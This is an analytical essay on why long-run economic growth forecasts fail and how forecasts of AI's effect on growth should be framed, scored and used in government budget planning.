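Aid Thoughts' objection that a failed forecast does not reveal why it failed is a good argument against any single diagnosis of Rosenstein-Rodan's errors. It matters less for the general claim, because economists also failed with extrapolation, growth regressions and plain judgement. Such different methods probably shared some faults, but the same oil shocks and debt crises also threw off the forecasts, so bad luck explains some of the errors.

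Pritchett and Summers think economists were slow to notice these faults because they explain past growth too confidently. In the late 1980s, many people credited Japan's growth to industrial policy, close links between companies and high investment. A decade later, the conventional wisdom was nearly the opposite. As late as 1979, the World Bank published a report explaining what it saw as Romania's economic miracle.

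### The five causes in AI forecasts

Most AI forecasts also depend mainly on one source of growth, so a mistake about that source directly affects the result. In Acemoglu's calculation, the source is doing today's tasks at lower cost. In the high simulations, it is machines replacing people in production and research. The OECD's estimates are a partial exception because they model adoption and shifts between industries separately. Surveys are another, since respondents can consider whatever they like.

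Acemoglu and Robinson said the 1961 projections failed because they neglected politics, but Acemoglu's own formula for AI's economic impact has no term for politics either. He names several effects that he leaves out and gives reasons for expecting them to be small within ten years. But Rosenstein-Rodan also named things that his formula left out, and naming an omission does not show how large its effect is.

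Robert Fogel, who documented how badly economists had misjudged East Asia, is a similar case. Pritchett and Summers note that in 2010 he forecast a Chinese GDP of $123 trillion by 2040, far above even the other bullish projections of the time. The two examples suggest that economists who know the record may still publish forecasts at the edge of the range, though they don't show that those forecasts are wrong.

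Extrapolation is easy to find in the high forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian, who thought that at the current pace of AI development American growth could rise from 2 or 3 per cent a year to more than 20 per cent within ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested growth of 30 per cent or more by the end of this decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns that forecast into a scenario in which world growth stays at its historical 2.07 per cent until the end of 2026, so nearly all of the increase would have to happen in the following four years.

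Low forecasts also rely on extrapolation. The task-based estimates mostly assume that AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level. An opinion article in the Gulf Times extrapolates from past disappointments instead. It notes that President Lyndon Johnson launched an inquiry in the 1960s into whether automation would eliminate most jobs, and that by the 1970s there was no sign of a surge in productivity. It concludes that hopes of a sustained rise in measured growth from AI are probably a delusion. But it omits the decade of faster American productivity growth that came with computers and the internet.

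Both kinds of forecast depend on coefficients that may change. Acemoglu's inputs reflect the prices and trials of the early 2020s. The growth models take their returns to research from a period when people did the research. Forecasts of AI's abilities, on which many economic forecasts depend, have also been unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a survey of AI researchers, the estimated date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

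Politics can change growth abruptly, and forecasters rarely predict these changes. Pritchett and Summers list 22 cases in which a country growing by more than 2 per cent a year made a large, sudden move towards democracy. Growth then slowed in 21 of them, and their average growth rate fell from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent. Regression to the mean probably accounts for a little over half of the fall, since a typical country growing at 4.8 per cent would have slowed to about 2.9 per cent anyway.

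AI forecasts, both low and high, mostly leave out politics. Forecasters who predict a small impact because they expect slow adoption allow for some friction from regulation and professional licensing, but not for a government removing it. Simulations that show a large impact generally assume that governments let machines replace people. The economist Diane Coyle, writing for Project Syndicate, notes that political and social debate has shaped every widely used technology, including electricity and sewage systems.

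The evidence on incentives is more one-sided. In 2000 John Chambers, the head of Cisco, which sold equipment for the internet, predicted that information technology would let the American economy grow by 5 per cent a year for the foreseeable future and that the internet would make up half of GDP by 2010. Companies that sell AI now publish forecasts of its effect, and they too benefit from high forecasts.

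But forecasters without such interests also get growth wrong. *How often do economic forecasters get it right?* (Morikawa 2020) examines ten-year growth forecasts for Japan made in 2006 and 2007 by 608 respondents, mostly academic economists. Their forecasts were 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year too high, even excluding the two years of the financial crisis. The Japanese government's forecast was 0.9 points too high, so political pressure can explain at most 0.3 or 0.4 points of its error. Specialists in macroeconomics did slightly worse than other economists.

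Forecasters who predict low growth may have an incentive too. An economist who wrongly predicts 2 per cent growth will have made the same mistake as many others, whereas one who wrongly predicts 20 per cent will look foolish. This would pull forecasts towards past growth rates, but nobody has measured the effect in AI forecasts.

### Steady growth in rich countries

Most failed forecasts were about poor countries, and growth in rich ones has been much steadier. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) reports that GDP per head in the OECD countries rose ninefold between 1900 and 2017, or about 1.9 per cent a year. Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts* finds that projections of American GDP based on its past trend would have changed little from the 1890s onwards, despite the Great Depression and the Second World War. Burgess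 and colleagues found that leaving out 2008 and 2009 almost eliminated the errors in growth forecasts for OECD countries but made little difference in most poorer regions.

This is a good reason to expect smaller errors for the United States than for Zambia. But small errors matter when the effect being forecast is also small. Morikawa's error of half a percentage point a year is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's yearly effect. Rich countries can also depart from their growth trend for a long time. Japan's GDP per head was only 12 per cent higher in 2011 than in 1991, whereas growth of 2 per cent a year would have made it 49 per cent higher. Its TFP doubled in the thirty years before 1991, then fell by 6 per cent over the next twenty.

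Steady past growth is also evidence about AI's likely effect on growth. The economist Tyler Cowen answered Bavarian's forecast by pointing to the changes that began around 1870. Electricity, consumer goods and fast transport produced an entirely different world within fifty years, yet Cowen knew of no extreme figures for GDP or productivity in that period. If those inventions did not push growth far above 2 per cent, AI would have to be very different from them to push it above 20.

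Davidson accepts the pattern but explains it in a way that allows for an exception. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can do the work of people, extra output can pay for AI workers, and the loop resumes. On this account, growth has been steady for 150 years because people were the only researchers. The same reasoning suggests that growth would fall below 2 per cent without AI, because the number of researchers will rise more slowly as population growth slows. AI could then add a full percentage point to growth while the measured rate barely changed.

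### Totals that are easier to forecast

World growth is easier to predict than the growth of a single country, because errors for individual countries partly cancel out. Rosenstein-Rodan's total for poor countries was reasonable even though his ranking of East Asian economies was not. In the conference version of *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers 2013), allowing for regression to the mean instead of extrapolating lowers the growth forecast for 2013–23 by 4.7 percentage points for China and 1.8 for India. It lowers the forecast for world growth by only one point, from 3.5 to 2.5 per cent, assuming that other countries grow at 2 per cent in both cases.

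However, errors in country forecasts cancel out in the world total only if they have separate causes. A drought in one country can offset an export boom in another, but a new technology reaches many countries at once. If economists underestimate AI, they will probably underestimate it nearly everywhere. The 2008 financial crisis also hit many countries at once, and ten-year forecasts of world growth were too high for nearly every year of the following decade. Forecasts of world growth are therefore most reliable when nothing large and new happens, and AI forecasts are meant to test whether that assumption holds.

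### Which past cases resemble AI?

Another objection is that AI is a new technology, while the old forecasts were mostly about whether poor countries would use aid, investment and known methods well. The failure of those forecasts may therefore be irrelevant to AI. Whether the record carries over depends on which past cases we compare AI with, and the main candidates lead to very different forecasts.

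| Past cases | What happened | Simplest forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries since about 1870 | Growth of about 2% a year, despite many major inventions | Little or no change in growth |
| Electricity and computers while they spread | Productivity growth rose by 0.8 to 1.3 points | About one extra point a year for a decade or so |
| The world economy over 10,000 years | Growth rose from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, then to 3% | Another tenfold rise, to 30% |

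The longest growth record implies the most dramatic forecast. In the data that Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent soon after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. A simple curve fitted to the data reaches infinite output by 2047, which is impossible. A related model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of growth above 30 per cent.

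There are strong reasons not to rely on that curve. Estimates of ancient output are highly uncertain, and the data may instead reflect a single large change around the industrial revolution. Models that fit the whole record have also overpredicted growth since 1960. Davidson would give more weight to the recent record for near-term forecasts and to the long record for distant ones. He concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible by 2100.

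The choice of reference class therefore depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that transformative AI would have to change every essential sector and every step of innovation. If AI changes only some of them, electricity and computers are better comparisons. A forecaster who can't settle this should give each class some weight.

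Pritchett and Summers compare growth forecasting with predicting the health of a 60-year-old, where the records of other 60-year-olds matter more than her own medical history. Forecasting AI's economic impact this way requires comparable cases, and economists disagree about what those are.

The table omits the failed forecasts for poor countries because they are evidence about forecasters, not about AI. They show what happens when economists apply a plausible formula outside the conditions in which they checked it, and it doesn't matter much whether the formula concerns aid or software. The financing gap is a close match for AI forecasts because it was also a claim about how much growth one input would add. Most other growth errors were about total growth, which wars and export prices also affect, so we can't apply their typical size directly to AI's contribution.

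### Does the argument rule out all forecasting?

The failed growth forecasts are a reason to give ranges that match the record for each kind of forecast, not to stop forecasting. Rejecting every forecast that shares some fault with the failed ones would rule out all forecasting, including of population and next year's tax revenue. Yet population projections did well in Burgess and colleagues' comparison, and the IMF's forecasts of the current year's growth have been about right on average. A government that refuses to forecast still has to write a budget, and, as AI Frontiers points out, every budget is an implicit bet on one of the possible futures.

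The record also suggests how wide the ranges should be. Professional forecasts of American productivity growth were up to 1.2 points a year too low in the 1990s and 1.2 points too high in 2004. If the latest ten-year forecast of 1.8 per cent is off by as much, growth could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.0 per cent. This range is based on only two episodes, so it should not count as a proper 80 per cent range, but it still covers nearly all the task-based estimates of AI's effect. No range built from past errors of this size would include growth of 10 or 30 per cent. A forecaster who gives such growth a meaningful probability needs a separate reason, such as the research loop or the very long record.

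The high forecasts also need wider ranges. Epoch AI's simulation gives 30 per cent growth at its default settings, but a forecast based on it should include the possibility that growth stays at 2 per cent because adoption, energy or some hard task holds it back.

### Why humility does not favour low forecasts

Unpredictability widens the range of AI's possible effects on growth in both directions, so it doesn't support a low forecast. People often treat it as a reason to expect little, as Coyle does in her essay. She describes the social changes that technologies bring as inherently unpredictable and notes how hard it is to measure what steam power added to growth. She then says that people should temper their expectations and that there is little reason to expect a significant boost to GDP growth in the short or medium term. The slow spread of earlier technologies does support a low short-term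 forecast.

Economists who overestimated Africa's growth in the 1960s also underestimated South Korea's and Taiwan's. Always lowering the forecasts would have reduced the error for Zambia but increased it for Taiwan. Pritchett and Summers note that pessimism about Africa was pervasive in the early 2000s, yet within about a decade African countries made up most of the world's fastest-growing economies.

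Regression to the mean cannot show whether average growth itself will change, so it supports low forecasts less than it may seem to. Müller and colleagues model each country's income as a common world trend plus the country's position relative to it, and they allow lasting changes in the trend's growth rate. Even with more than a century of data for 113 countries, their projections for the next 100 years have very wide ranges.

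A survey that Davidson cites shows how a narrow range can almost rule out a large change in growth. The experts expected GDP per head to grow by 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of growth above 5 per cent is about 0.4 per cent. The organisers showed respondents growth rates for the twentieth century but no information about longer trends or advanced AI, and did not ask about extreme outcomes.

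Widening the forecast range can raise the expected effect of AI on growth. AI could lower growth, for instance through wasted investment or political turmoil, but few published estimates are below zero, while several are above 10 percentage points. If most of the added uncertainty is on the high side, the average rises even though the most likely outcome stays the same.

### A forecast with three outcomes

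Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will add 0.1, 1 or 8 percentage points to yearly growth over the next ten years. The weights below are invented.

| Points added each year | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.045 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.400 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.200 |
| **Mean** | | **1.645** |

The most likely outcome is 0.1 points. The median is 1 point, because the chance of 0.1 is less than half and the chance of 1 or less is 85 per cent. The mean is about 1.6 points, and 73 per cent of it comes from the least likely case. All three numbers accurately summarise the same beliefs, so a headline writer could call this forecaster a sceptic or an optimist, depending on which one they used.

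The mean also depends on the probability given to the 8-point case, which is the hardest to defend. If the forecaster lowers it from 15 to 10 per cent and adds the difference to the middle case, the mean falls to 1.3. If the forecaster raises it to 20 per cent and takes the difference from the middle case, the mean is 2.0. The median is 1 point throughout. Adding even a 1 per cent chance of 100 extra points would raise the mean by about one point. A forecaster who reports a mean should therefore say what evidence supports the most extreme case.

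Compounding makes the high case matter even more. If the economy would grow 2 per cent a year without AI, after ten years it would be 1.23, 1.34 or 2.59 times its present size in the three cases. The average of these, using the same weights, is 1.48. Steady growth of 4.0 per cent a year would produce that, which is 2 points a year more than without AI, compared with the 1.6 points found by averaging the growth rates.

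### Reporting, scoring and planning

An AI forecast should give a median, a range and the probability of the extreme cases. Authors should also say whether a projection is a forecast or a scenario, because readers easily confuse the two. Burgess and colleagues write that climate studies often emphasised the scenarios with the highest and lowest warming, which could give the impression that the highest one was business as usual. The researchers may have meant it as one possibility among several. Headlines that set Acemoglu's 0.07 beside Epoch AI's 30 could lead readers to make the same mistake.

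Forecasts must include probabilities to be scored, because one outcome cannot show whether a single number was reasonable. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between each possible outcome's stated probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), then adds up the squares, so lower is better. We can use it to compare the forecaster above with a confident sceptic who gives the same outcomes probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent.

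| What AI adds | Score of the 45–40–15 forecast | Score of the 90–8–2 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1 point | 0.59 | 1.66 |
| 8 points | 1.09 | 1.78 |

The sceptic's forecast will score much better than the wider one if AI adds little to growth, and much worse otherwise. If the wider forecast's probabilities are right, it will score about 0.6 on average and the sceptic's about 0.9, where lower is better. But we will observe AI's effect on growth over the next decade only once, so the sceptic could win by luck.

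AI's contribution to growth also never appears in the statistics, because it is the difference between actual growth and what growth would have been without AI. Forecasters should therefore also give probabilities for many things that statisticians can measure within a year or two, such as the share of hospitals that use AI or productivity growth in software firms. Their scores on those questions would show whose judgement to trust more on AI's contribution to growth.

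AI Frontiers suggests measures that would distinguish the competing forecasts. If copywriters' wages fall while nurses' and teachers' wages hold steady, AI is doing easy tasks but not hard ones. If adoption spreads from technology and finance to health care, institutions are a weaker barrier than those with low forecasts assume. If research output begins to rise with computing power instead of with the number of researchers, the research loop may be operating.

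Forecasters can decide in advance how much such evidence would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain away bad news later. Suppose the chance of widespread use of AI in health care by 2029 is 10 per cent if AI will add 0.1 points a year, 20 per cent if it will add 1 point, and 60 per cent if it will add 8. If hospitals do adopt it widely, the weights of 45, 40 and 15 become 21, 37 and 42, and the mean rises to 3.7 points. If they don't, the weights become 52, 41 and 8, and the mean falls to 1.1.

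AI Frontiers warns governments against simply averaging extreme forecasts. Suppose a government collects 40 per cent of GDP in tax and spends the same amount. It expects growth to match the average forecast, so it lets spending grow by 3.6 per cent a year and makes no adjustment for ten years.

| AI adds | GDP growth | Budget in year ten, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.1% | Deficit of 6.3% of GDP |
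| 1 point | 3.0% | Deficit of 2.4% of GDP |
| 8 points | 10.0% | Surplus of 18% of GDP |

The plan is correct on average but produces a deficit in cases with a combined probability of 85 per cent. A safer plan would let spending grow by 2.1 per cent and increase it when the extra tax revenue arrives. The government would lose some years of higher spending if AI turned out to be powerful, but would avoid a debt crisis if AI didn't.

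Faster growth would also make borrowing more expensive. Standard theory predicts that higher productivity growth raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). Kishor found that median forecasts of the two in the Philadelphia Fed's survey tended to move in opposite directions before 2010 (a correlation of −0.54) but have tended to move together since 2011 (0.61). A finance ministry that counts on AI to shrink its debt should also raise its forecast of interest costs.

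A government that is cautious about spending can still make the opposite mistake of preparing too little. AI Frontiers describes a government that expects modest growth, leaves its unemployment and retraining systems unchanged, and then faces mass job losses. Preparing for that can cost little. Suppose a plan to expand unemployment benefits quickly costs 0.1 per cent of GDP a year to keep ready and would prevent losses of 2 per cent of GDP a year if AI added 8 points. The plan is worth having if the chance of that case is above 5 per cent. The forecaster with the invented weights puts the chance at 15 per cent, so the plan would be worth having even if the true chance were slightly less than half that.
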